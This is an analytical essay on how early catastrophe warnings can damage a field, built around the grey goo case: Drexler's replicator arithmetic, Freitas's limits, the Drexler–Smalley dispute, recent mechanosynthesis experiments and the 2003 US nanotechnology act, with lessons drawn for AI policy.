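# Grey goo and other early warnings of catastrophe that damaged a field, and what they suggest for AI policy

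## How an early warning can harm the field it concerns

An early warning is a public claim that some technology or natural process could do great harm, made before anyone has the evidence to settle the matter. Writers on the subject mostly worry about warnings that governments ignored. The European Environment Agency, which gathers environmental evidence for the European Union, calls those cases "false negatives". It uses "false positives" for cases where a government regulated as a precaution and the rule later turned out to be unnecessary.

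A warning can damage the field it is about. Researchers may lose grants or standing, officials may write rules for the wrong problem or stop listening, and the danger, if there is one, may go unstudied. The best-known charge of this kind concerns "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 name for runaway self-replicating machines that consume the living world. Critics say the idea hurt nanotechnology. Such charges are easy to make but hard to check, and they matter to anyone deciding whether to raise a frightening possibility now, later, in private or not at all.

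A *tail risk* is an outcome that people judge unlikely or very uncertain but that would be extremely harmful if it happened, such as a new virus that has a 5 per cent chance of emerging within three years and would kill millions. *Policy entry* means starting to press governments or official bodies on a risk that few people yet work on, as when two or three virologists ask a health ministry to pay for a vaccine against that virus. *Stigma* is a loss of standing that makes researchers, funders or officials avoid a subject whatever its merits. Cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear reactions can run at about room temperature, has been stigmatised ever since.

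Only a handful of people are still pressing governments about some of the possible dangers of artificial intelligence, and they may set the vocabulary, the reputation and the first rules for everyone who comes after. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, rated AI policy as perhaps the riskiest area it recommends, because people dispute the problem's legitimacy, its reputation is unsettled and success is hard to measure.

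### Four ways a warning can do harm

**Insiders expel the warner.** A field depends on grants and public permission. When one of its own members warns that the work could end in catastrophe, the others have a reason to tell funders that this person is not a real scientist and that the field does not work on the feared technology. This report uses *boundary-drawing* to mean efforts by members of a field to define some people or ideas as outside real science. The idea comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. His 1983 paper, *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asks how scientists draw that line in practice and what they gain by it, leaving aside the philosophical question of what truly separates science from everything else.

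Gieryn argued that scientists pick whichever description of science suits their opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall told audiences that science was practical and empirical when contrasting it with religion, and theoretical and pure when contrasting it with engineering. According to Gieryn, this happens when a profession wants to expand into territory that others claim, keep authority and money from rivals within, or protect its independence by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. The last two apply to a colleague who predicts disaster.

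A field can keep what it finds useful in a rival body of work and still shut out the person most identified with it. This happened in the Edinburgh quarrel over phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal the strengths of the mind. George Combe, a leading phrenologist, was popularly regarded as a scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists argued that he was mixing science with religion, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he was bypassing experts to appeal to the public. He failed to get the university's chair of Logic, and he could not get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychology later absorbed some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, but still did not admit Combe.

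Phrenology was wrong, so its exclusion is weak evidence that fields should be more tolerant. Gieryn also did not think the anatomists were acting in bad faith. Science is both practical and pure, and scientists can choose either description without lying. Drawing boundaries is often just how a field gets rid of bad work, but the same methods also work against people who are right. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis realised in 1847 that handwashing saved patients, and infections on his unit fell sharply. After a series of miscommunications and hospital politics, his colleagues came to regard him as a crank and abandoned the practice. 80,000 Hours partly blames Semmelweis for failing to explain himself or keep his colleagues' support.

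Expulsion does the most damage when the stigma spreads from the person to the subject. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls this a "reputation trap". As Price (2022) describes it in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, anyone who approaches the subject with an open mind risks sharing its disgrace, and the people already working on it cannot persuade others because their bad reputation outweighs their evidence. His example is cold fusion. Physicists usually justify ignoring it by saying that other laboratories failed to reproduce the original results. Price replies that a failure to replicate is always provisional, so later positive results deserved at least a look.

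One can accept that and still think cold fusion very unlikely, as most physicists do. Price concedes that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated. He argues for treating possible catastrophes differently because delay can do more harm there. Science usually sorts good ideas from bad ones eventually, and for most questions a delay of some decades is bearable, but it may not be if the neglected idea concerned a pandemic.

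**A warning can direct attention and rules to the wrong danger.** The most vivid version of a danger spreads most widely, but it isn't necessarily the most likely. Officials and legislators have limited time and patience, so work on the vivid version comes partly at the expense of less dramatic hazards.

Early mistakes of this sort are hard to undo. According to 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), the first people to work on a neglected problem have a disproportionate influence on its reputation, on who joins later and on decisions that shape its long-term course. The charity learned this from its early promotion of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. It accepted some easy publicity for the idea without being confident that it was the best advice. Many people still think it is the charity's main recommendation, despite several statements to the contrary.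 80,000 Hours says such impressions last because most people give a new subject a few moments' attention and keep their first impression, journalists draw on earlier coverage, terms are hard to replace, and a stated view attracts people who already share it.

The first person to speak may also have views that are unusual in the field. Suppose ten people each estimate the value of a risky public step, and their estimates are right on average. If each can act alone, the step goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of the ten thinks it worthwhile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the unilateralist's curse. It applies to raising a danger in policy debate, because one person with a newspaper column can publicize the danger even if nine better-informed colleagues would have waited.

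Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tested the complaint that precaution produces a great deal of needless regulation by examining 88 alleged false alarms. According to the website Irish Environment, they judged only four to be genuine false alarms: the US response to swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. In about 30 of the others, the evidence pointed to a real risk, and the rest were unresolved or depended on how the risk was defined. This is good evidence against the people who compiled the allegations, but weaker evidence about warnings in general, because critics of regulation chose the 88 cases, and a rule can address a real hazard while drawing attention from a larger one.

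**Opponents stop the research that would measure the danger.** Finding out how bad something would be often requires doing a little of it under controlled conditions. People alarmed by the warning may see the experiment as the first step towards the thing itself, and press a government, a funder or a host institution to cancel it. If they succeed, the uncertainty that prompted the warning remains. This does more harm with a tail risk than with a familiar hazard because, as Price points out, data on novel and rare dangers are scarce and much of the assessment has to rely on speculation.

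Restrictions can also deter researchers they do not directly cover. In 1982, amid warnings that American science was strengthening the Soviet military, the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that such controls would deter scientists from choosing militarily sensitive topics and so weaken the country's defences. Gieryn observed that the panel's recommendations also served scientists' professional interests. But the deterrent effect the panel described is plausible, and it would apply equally to a young researcher choosing between a controversial subject and an uncontroversial one.

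Not every halted experiment is a loss. Some research would increase the danger it claims to study, and some findings would mostly help people who want to cause harm. Whether a cancellation did damage depends on what the experiment could have revealed and whether anyone could have learned it more safely.

**People are less likely to believe later warnings.** Most warnings about unlikely disasters will not come true, even when they are sound. If ten independent dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is about 60 per cent (0.95^10). The public will therefore probably hear ten warnings and see no disasters, although acting on every warning may have been sensible.

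In an experiment reported in *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), 397 Americans imagined being experts who could warn society about a virus with a 5 per cent chance of emerging and recommend a $10 billion vaccine. If the virus would kill two million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths, and the vaccine costs $100,000 for each expected death it prevents, which is cheap by the standards of rich countries. But there is a 95 per cent chance that the virus won't emerge and the money will look wasted. Participants who would have to give their names rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7 on average, against 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous. The named participants also worried more about blame, at 4.12 against 2.90.

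The ten studies covered 5,342 people, and the same reluctance appeared in American and Chinese samples, among local policymakers and among AI researchers. The fear has some basis. Judges and lawyers in one of the studies thought a warning less justified when the risk had not materialised, although the warner knew the same amount in either case. People did blame a mistaken warner less if the warner had stated how unlikely the event was. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and a gap of 0.7 on a seven-point scale is modest, so I would not rely on the size of the effect. Only real cases can settle whether a failed alarm about one danger makes people disbelieve a different person who warns about another, which the results of Caviola and colleagues do not establish.

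A warning can also seem mistaken afterwards because it prompted the action that prevented the harm. Such a warning is *self-defeating*. The sociologist Robert Merton is better known for the opposite idea, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank that collapses because a rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he described the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. He noted that predictions about human affairs become part of the situation they describe, whereas predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit.

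Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates Merton's point with the twentieth-century warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation. In its account, the warnings helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation on that scale unlikely. It is hard to prove that a warning succeeded, however. Farmers and seed companies had their own reasons to want bigger harvests, so nobody can say exactly how much these warnings contributed.

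When nothing happens after a warning, the danger may never have existed, it may have been real but avoided by luck, or the precautions may have worked. These explanations are hard to tell apart without close study, and people still argue over which best fits the Y2K computer problem. The most useful evidence usually comes from comparing places that took precautions with places that did not.

### Three tests for blaming a warning

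A field's decline after a warning doesn't prove that the warning caused it. Three questions help to check the connection, and Combe's case is a convenient one to try them on, even though he didn't warn of catastrophe. Suppose somebody claims that phrenology lost its place in science because of his campaigning.

A warning can only have caused damage that came after it, so an account of the harm needs to name the damage (a cancelled grant, a bad statute or a closed laboratory, not just embarrassment) and date it. Combe's exclusions came after he had become prominent. But the *Edinburgh Review* was already calling phrenology "trash" in 1803, fifteen years before Combe was telling audiences to test the theory for themselves, so he may have made the hostility worse but cannot have started it.

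One test is whether the people who did the damage cited the warning. Minutes, speeches, rejection letters and the text of a law are better evidence of this than memoirs one of the parties wrote decades later. Combe's opponents openly objected to his religious ambitions and his appeals to the public, so the claim does well on this test. But a stated reason can be a pretext, and if Gieryn is right, scientists tend to give whichever reason puts the boundary of science where they need it. Silence is ambiguous too, because officials may avoid mentioning a stigmatised subject.

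The case that Combe's campaigning damaged phrenology is weak, because the field would very probably have lost its standing even with a more tactful advocate. The anatomists had their authority and their place in the universities to defend, whatever he said in public. The philosopher William Hamilton also ran experiments that contradicted Combe's claim that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women.

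The last test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. A similar field that had no famous warning, or the same field in another country, can provide an imperfect comparison. A warning can also be partly responsible for the harm. It may hasten the end of funding for a programme that was going to lose it anyway, or give the programme's opponents a phrase they use for years.

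## Grey goo and the dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley

Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, while a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The book popularised the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler used more narrowly than most people do now. He wrote about the *molecular assembler*, a proposed device that would build structures by holding reactive molecules in exact positions until they bond. Making products with atomic precision in this way later became known as *molecular manufacturing*.

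*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, bring people close to immortality and make it possible to colonise the solar system. A chapter called "Engines of Destruction" dealt with the dangers. Drexler believed somebody would build assemblers sooner or later, so he wanted society to think through the consequences well beforehand. He co-founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, California, to help with that.

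### How an assembler would copy itself

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle 2004) reprints Drexler's 1986 design at length. It was a box of about a million atoms with a robot arm a hundred atoms long. A tape would carry the instructions, conveyors would bring in molecules, and the arm would move each one into place, where it would bond on contact. Drexler based his estimate of the arm's speed partly on enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells. A fast enzyme handles almost a million molecules a second. The arm would also be fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could swing back and forth about fifty million times faster, and a million movements a second would be slow for it.

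To copy itself, the assembler would need several more arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that the whole machine would contain under 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

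He then imagined one such machine floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. If the machine and all its descendants copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion. The first machine working alone would make only 36 copies in that time.

If each machine weighs as much as a billion carbon atoms, the 69 billion machines together weigh only a little over a milligram. Thirty more doublings, which take just over eight hours, bring the total past a tonne. If the doubling continued, the machines would outweigh the Earth about 38 hours from the start. No bottle could hold enough material for that, and Drexler wrote plainly that replicators would need materials, energy and instructions.

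The passage on grey goo is only a few paragraphs long. Drexler suggested that artificial "plants" with leaves as efficient as solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust in days. He chose the name to suggest that machines could displace all life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass, though they would not have to be grey or gooey. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

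It would be much harder for a machine to copy itself in the wild than in a bottle, where it gets the chemicals it needs. A grey goo machine would have to make its parts out of wood, grass, insects and whatever else it landed on. Even bacteria that divide every 15 or 20 minutes can digest only a few kinds of food and need the right temperature and acidity.

### What the doubling example leaves out

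Drexler's arithmetic assumes that the billionth machine finds food and energy as easily as the first. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined that assumption in a paper dated April 2000. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the worst case. He took a smaller machine than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms and a replication time of 100 seconds, and let it grow without any limit except the carbon in living things. The mass of machines after time *t* is then

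M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) and τ is the replication time. The carbon in the living world could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those masses is about 76, so the conversion takes 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Freitas then added physical limits. Machines drifting at ordinary wind speed, about 10 metres a second, would need around a month to spread over the Earth from one place. Releasing them from 10,000 evenly spaced places would cut this to six hours, and from a million places to 40 minutes. A laboratory accident has only one starting point, so the very fast versions of grey goo require somebody to distribute the machines deliberately. Some chemical elements would also run short. The designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, which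 could slow replication by a factor of up to 41, though a designer could choose a different composition.

Heat is the tightest limit. Breaking and forming chemical bonds releases energy, and in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* Freitas used Drexler's own estimate of about 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram of product. The living world weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so converting it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the machines did the last doubling in 100 seconds, they would give off heat at tens of thousands of times the rate at which the Earth receives sunlight, and would burn the living matter they feed on.

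The process would have to last about 20 months to keep the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas took as roughly the level climate scientists would notice at once. The heat would then amount to about a twentieth of the incoming sunlight. He also worked through a case in which the Earth's surface warms to 27°C. Heat starts to slow the machines when they have consumed only 0.001 per cent of living matter, with about 17 doublings still to go. Those doublings would take less than half an hour at 100 seconds each, but take about seven months with the heat limit.

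The estimate of months assumes that the machines waste much of their energy as heat. Drexler thought that a nearly reversible chemistry might give off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and pointed out that plants use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

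Freitas also described a quicker danger from "gray dust", airborne machines that use sunlight and the carbon in the air. They could block out the Sun in about two days, taking only three and a half hours to go from dimming it by 1 per cent to covering it completely. He considered such machines very difficult to build, and he thought that dust monitors could detect them much earlier. But the defences he proposed were also nanorobots, which nobody can make.

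Freitas wanted molecular manufacturing to succeed, so he had an interest in showing that it could be safe, but the heat calculation is ordinary physics that anyone can redo. It implies that for most designs the catastrophe would take months rather than hours or days, and people could detect it if they were looking. Freitas also argued that an omnivorous replicator would take a long and deliberate engineering effort, so it was very unlikely to appear by accident. That makes grey goo mainly a question about weapons, rather than the accidents Drexler described in his famous sentence.

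### Bill Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay was likely to reach more people than a technical paper about waste heat that appeared the same month. World Wide Words' *Grey goo* summarises Joy's argument that self-assembling machines might get out of control and convert the planet, and everything living on it, into a useless mass. Joy had spent his career building computers, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

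Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. University of Toronto Magazine describes its villains as swarms of tiny flying robots that evolve and "infect" people, causing them to melt. The replicators in Drexler's 1986 book were mindless and destroyed life by outcompeting it for materials, while Crichton's swarms attack people directly. Freitas's limits hardly apply to the novel, because a swarm can kill a few people without processing the whole biosphere. Readers who met the idea through *Prey* would have come away with a vivid picture of nanotechnology but without learning the conditions that Drexler or Freitas had attached to it.

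Baum names the essay and the novel as two notable examples of how the darker side of nanotechnology reached the public, so it is hard to say how much of the later fear was due to Drexler. He supplied the idea and the phrase, but by 2003 many people had probably heard of grey goo from somebody else.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and credited it with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research programme in the field, but he also concluded that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible.

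Smalley set out his reasons in *Scientific American* in September 2001, as two problems. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for people interested in cryonics, summarizes both. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction depends on the atoms around a new bond as well as the two that join, so Smalley thought an assembler would have to control many atoms at once, and that manipulators made of atoms would be too bulky to fit. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a tool that binds a fragment firmly enough to carry it may not release it at the right place.

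Drexler replied in an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters on 1 December 2003, two days before President George W. Bush signed the US nanotechnology law. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and said he had been proposing since 1981 to position molecules, not atoms. An assembler would take hold of a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right spot. The atoms inside the molecule would stay attached to their neighbours, as they do in any reaction, so the assembler would need no fingers to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

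This was a good answer to the argument about fingers, but Drexler's complaint that Smalley had attacked a straw man was only partly fair. In the 1986 book, the assembler's arm moves pieces into place "atom by atom (or group by group)". A reader could reasonably have thought that Drexler sometimes meant single atoms.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes and used it to argue against the assembler. If the assembler used something like an enzyme, he asked, where would the enzymes come from, and how would the machine choose the right one and detect and replace damaged ones? Enzymes also work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could not make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make many materials, but they do not make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry with the precision of enzymes but without water, Smalley thought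 it had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to "tell us about this new chemistry".

Drexler rejected both options. He modeled his proposal on a factory rather than a cell, and traced the idea to a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined machines building smaller machines. A desktop "nanofactory" would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming swarms of replicators. Computers would control it, conveyors would carry the parts, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. The smallest devices would make chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, a process called *mechanosynthesis*.

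In a liquid, molecules bump into one another at random, and a chemist relies on differences in reactivity to get the right product. In Drexler's factory, a molecule would meet only the partner the machine brought to it, so most unwanted reactions would never start. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, the designer would change the arrangement or make something else. Drexler calculated that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switch.

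The factory also differed from the microscopic swarms Drexler described in 1986. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* explains that the idea of swarms came from using biology as proof that molecular machines were possible, and that later analysis found swarms to be far from the most efficient way to manufacture. Drexler had published the factory design in 1992 in a technical book, *Nanosystems*. But Smalley kept asking about the "self-replicating nanobot" of *Engines of Creation*, so for much of the exchange the two men were arguing about different machines. Drexler was partly responsible, since far more people knew his older idea.

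In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but said it is usually not the one you want. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that a robot arm can control only a few of those dimensions. In his view, controlling the reaction required a large, jointed group of atoms around it, which meant something very like an enzyme, working in a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that mechanical positioning would work for more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

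Smalley then said that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed that Drexler implicitly agreed with him. But lacking a plan for a machine is different from believing that it cannot exist. Drexler's position in 2003 also had an obvious weakness, because he relied on theory, computer models and comparisons with biology, and did not point to anybody who had used mechanosynthesis to build a chosen structure.

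### The argument about public fear

In their letters, Drexler and Smalley disagreed about how talk of danger affects a field, as well as about chemistry. Smalley worried that speculation about nanotechnology's dangers would weaken public support. Drexler quoted him as calling the idea a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Drexler argued instead that the potential for abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to work on the technology, and that neglecting it would amount to unilateral disarmament. He also warned that reassuring the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually cause a backlash against Smalley's colleagues.

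Smalley's evidence came from a talk he had given a few weeks earlier to about 700 pupils at schools near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays beforehand on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he read the top 30. By his account, almost half of the writers assumed that nanobots could copy themselves, and most feared a future in which such machines had spread across the world. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to join him in showing children that there would be "no such monster".

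Thirty essays chosen as the best cannot show what the public believed, what most of those pupils believed, or where the fear came from. *Prey* had come out the year before, and it may have frightened teenagers who had never heard of Drexler. Smalley did not mention a lost grant, a cancelled project or an official who had turned against nanotechnology. He described frightened children, which is a real harm but a different one from damage to the field.

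Whether assemblers are possible and whether talk of them harms research are logically independent questions. Smalley ran them together by arguing that people should stop worrying because assemblers were impossible. His reassurance would therefore fail if he was wrong about the chemistry, although Freitas had already given reasons for calm that did not depend on assemblers being impossible. By 2004 the Foresight Institute was also trying to reassure people, in a press release titled *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*.

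Smalley's language also fits the pattern Gieryn described, in which scientists place a rival outside real science. He wrote that he had led Drexler into a room "to talk about real chemistry", and that Drexler had walked out and back into a "pretend world". Smalley had a professional interest in separating a young and expensive research programme from grey goo, but that does not make his serious chemical objections wrong.

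### Testing the chemistry

More than twenty years later, there is some experimental evidence on the chemical part of the dispute. It comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has support from the Canadian government. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the best-known supporters of Drexler's programme, have co-written papers for the company.

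The experiments use a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. In the usual version, a sharp metal tip moves over a surface, and the instrument maps the atoms by measuring a tiny current across the gap. The arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is hard to know and can change during use, which makes the tip a poor chemical tool. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this setup. Their moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the sharp tips. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, on top, two carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. The researchers can use a molecule to image the silicon before the two react, so they know what is on both sides of the gap.

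In their first demonstration, they coated the silicon with hydrogen and used the molecules to remove single hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then added carbon, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They worked at 4 K (about −269°C) in a high vacuum.

The researchers first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create two reactive sites. They then applied a voltage to strip the iodine from one of the molecular tools and expose its carbon. They lined the tool up with the sites, set the voltage to zero and moved the two surfaces together. If nothing happened, they drew back, took another image and tried again 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the distance between the two carbon atoms. Eventually the carbon bonded to the silicon. As the surfaces separated, the carbon came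 away from the tool and settled across the two sites. The researchers could then use a fresh tool to inspect the result.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried similar operations on silicon without the hydrogen coating.

| Operation | Surface and temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated, 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
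| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Hydrogen-coated, 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated, 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | Hydrogen-coated, 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | Hydrogen-coated, 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
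| Place a pair of carbon atoms | Bare, 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare, 4 K | 63 of 63 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare, 77 K | 100 of 100 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |

These results count heavily against Smalley's claim that precise mechanical chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid. The tool is a small rigid molecule that works in a vacuum, and a simple movement in one direction was enough. It also has none of the manipulator "fingers" that Smalley argued would be too fat.

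The sticky fingers problem is real, and the experiments are a fairly severe test of it. When the surfaces separate, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the silicon has to break. By the team's calculations, the two bonds are almost equally strong, at 5.200 electronvolts for the tool and 5.139 for the silicon. The carbon usually transferred to the silicon, although bond strength alone might suggest that it would stay on the tool about half the time. This is good news for mechanosynthesis, but it also suggests that simple calculations of the kind available in 2003 could not reliably predict what would happen.

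Smalley's remark that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction holds up better on bare silicon, where the tool delivered its carbon only 54 per cent of the time and, in many of the other attempts, pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The researchers changed the conditions, much as Drexler had said they should. A hydrogen coating with two chosen gaps in it raised the success rate to 93 per cent. To remove silicon deliberately, they shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with another carbon atom, which binds more strongly. The new tool removed silicon every time. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they found it and removed it with another tool, a first step towards the error correction Smalley had asked about.

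Biostasis concludes that in these limited systems, fat and sticky fingers were design problems, not fundamental prohibitions. That seems right, although people who hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies have a reason to welcome the result. Smalley's more cautious prediction, that the list of workable reactions would be very short, is still open. So far the company has shown it can remove hydrogen and silicon and add carbon pairs. Its longest carbon chain has four atoms, and its largest carbon pattern is an X of nine separate pairs. Nobody has used this method to make a radio or a laser, two of Smalley's examples.

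The success rates are high for a difficult experiment but low for manufacturing. If the four carbon steps in the table are independent, the chance that all of them work is about 70 per cent. At 93 per cent a step, a structure that needed 100 steps would come out perfect about once in a thousand attempts, unless the operator could repair mistakes. Drexler's simplest assembler had a million atoms, so it would probably need far more than 100 steps.

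Speed is a bigger obstacle. Cowie and colleagues do not give a time for each step, but every placement involves several approaches, with a new image after each. At an illustrative rate of one carbon pair a minute, a later version working nonstop would need about 950 years to assemble the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator, which he expected to copy itself in 17 minutes. Many probes working in parallel could shorten this, but the company has not demonstrated that.

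Nothing in these experiments copies itself, either. Chemists make the tools by conventional methods and deposit them on the surface as a vapour, and each tool changes when it reacts, so the next step needs a fresh one. The microscope that moves them is an ordinary large machine built by people. A grey goo replicator would have to make its own tools, motors and computer out of leaves and soil, in warm and wet surroundings. The CBN tools have so far worked only on clean silicon in a vacuum at −196°C or below.

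## How molecular manufacturing was cut out of nanotechnology policy

None of these results existed in 2003, when the US Congress was writing its first law on nanotechnology. The House wanted an official answer to the question Drexler and Smalley were arguing about, but by the time President Bush signed the law in December, Congress had replaced that question with one chemists could already answer.

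The US House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* would have given the National Academy of Sciences three years to complete a "study on molecular manufacturing". Its reviewers would have described the state of the technology, identified the main barriers and surveyed relevant research already under way. They would also have tried to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they would have estimated when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommended a research agenda. A second study, on "safe nanotechnology", would have considered whether self-replicating machines needed standards or guidelines. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary of the same title by the US National Institutes of Health.

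In July 2003, the American Institute of Physics listed the two studies as a feature of the House bill, while the Senate bill would set up two centres. Five senators, including John McCain of Arizona, later submitted an amendment to the Senate bill, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate passed an amended text on 18 November, and the House accepted it by voice vote two days later, as the NIH's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* records.

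The table compares the House's instructions with those in the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003).

| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Tasks within that study | State of the technology, barriers, current research, consensus on feasibility, timetable, research agenda | None listed |
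| Safety study: self-replicating machines and their release | Included | Included |
| Safety study: "distribution of molecular manufacturing development" | Included | Absent |
| Safety study: use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence | Included | Included |

Molecules self-assemble when random motion brings them together in many arrangements and the stable ones last, as when ice crystals form. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) gives a more impressive example, the bacterial ribosome, whose 55 or so proteins and several pieces of RNA assemble by themselves in a test tube. Manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make semi-permeable membranes and simple medical sensors. Drexler instead proposed a machine that would put each molecule where the designer wanted it.

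### Who asked for the change

Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote the industry newsletter *TNT Weekly*, first assumed that Congress had confused self-assembly with molecular assemblers. They compared the new study to an inquiry into whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. The journalist Howard Lovy disagreed in *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), a post on his blog Nanobot. He pointed to the House version and argued that people who understood nanotechnology had checked the final wording very carefully. Harper and Holister then heard the same from other sources and changed their minds in a later issue, available as the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* (2003).

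The texts support Lovy. The House wanted a study of "the technical feasibility of the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular scale". The Act has almost the same sentence, with "molecular self-assembly for" inserted, but it omits the heading and the list of tasks that mentioned molecular manufacturing. It also omits molecular manufacturing from the list of safety topics. A confused drafter might have made one of these changes, but probably not all of them.

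The best evidence about who wanted molecular manufacturing cut from the policy comes from Nathan Tinker, executive vice president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for mainstream nanotechnology companies. A columnist reported his account in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004). Tinker said that in autumn 2003 the Alliance's leaders told McCain's staff that the House's plan to study molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines was troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with fairly clear market potential in the next 15 years or so. People were talking about a $5 million budget for the study, and Tinker doubted that it would produce much more than a collection of Drexler's writings and old conference papers.

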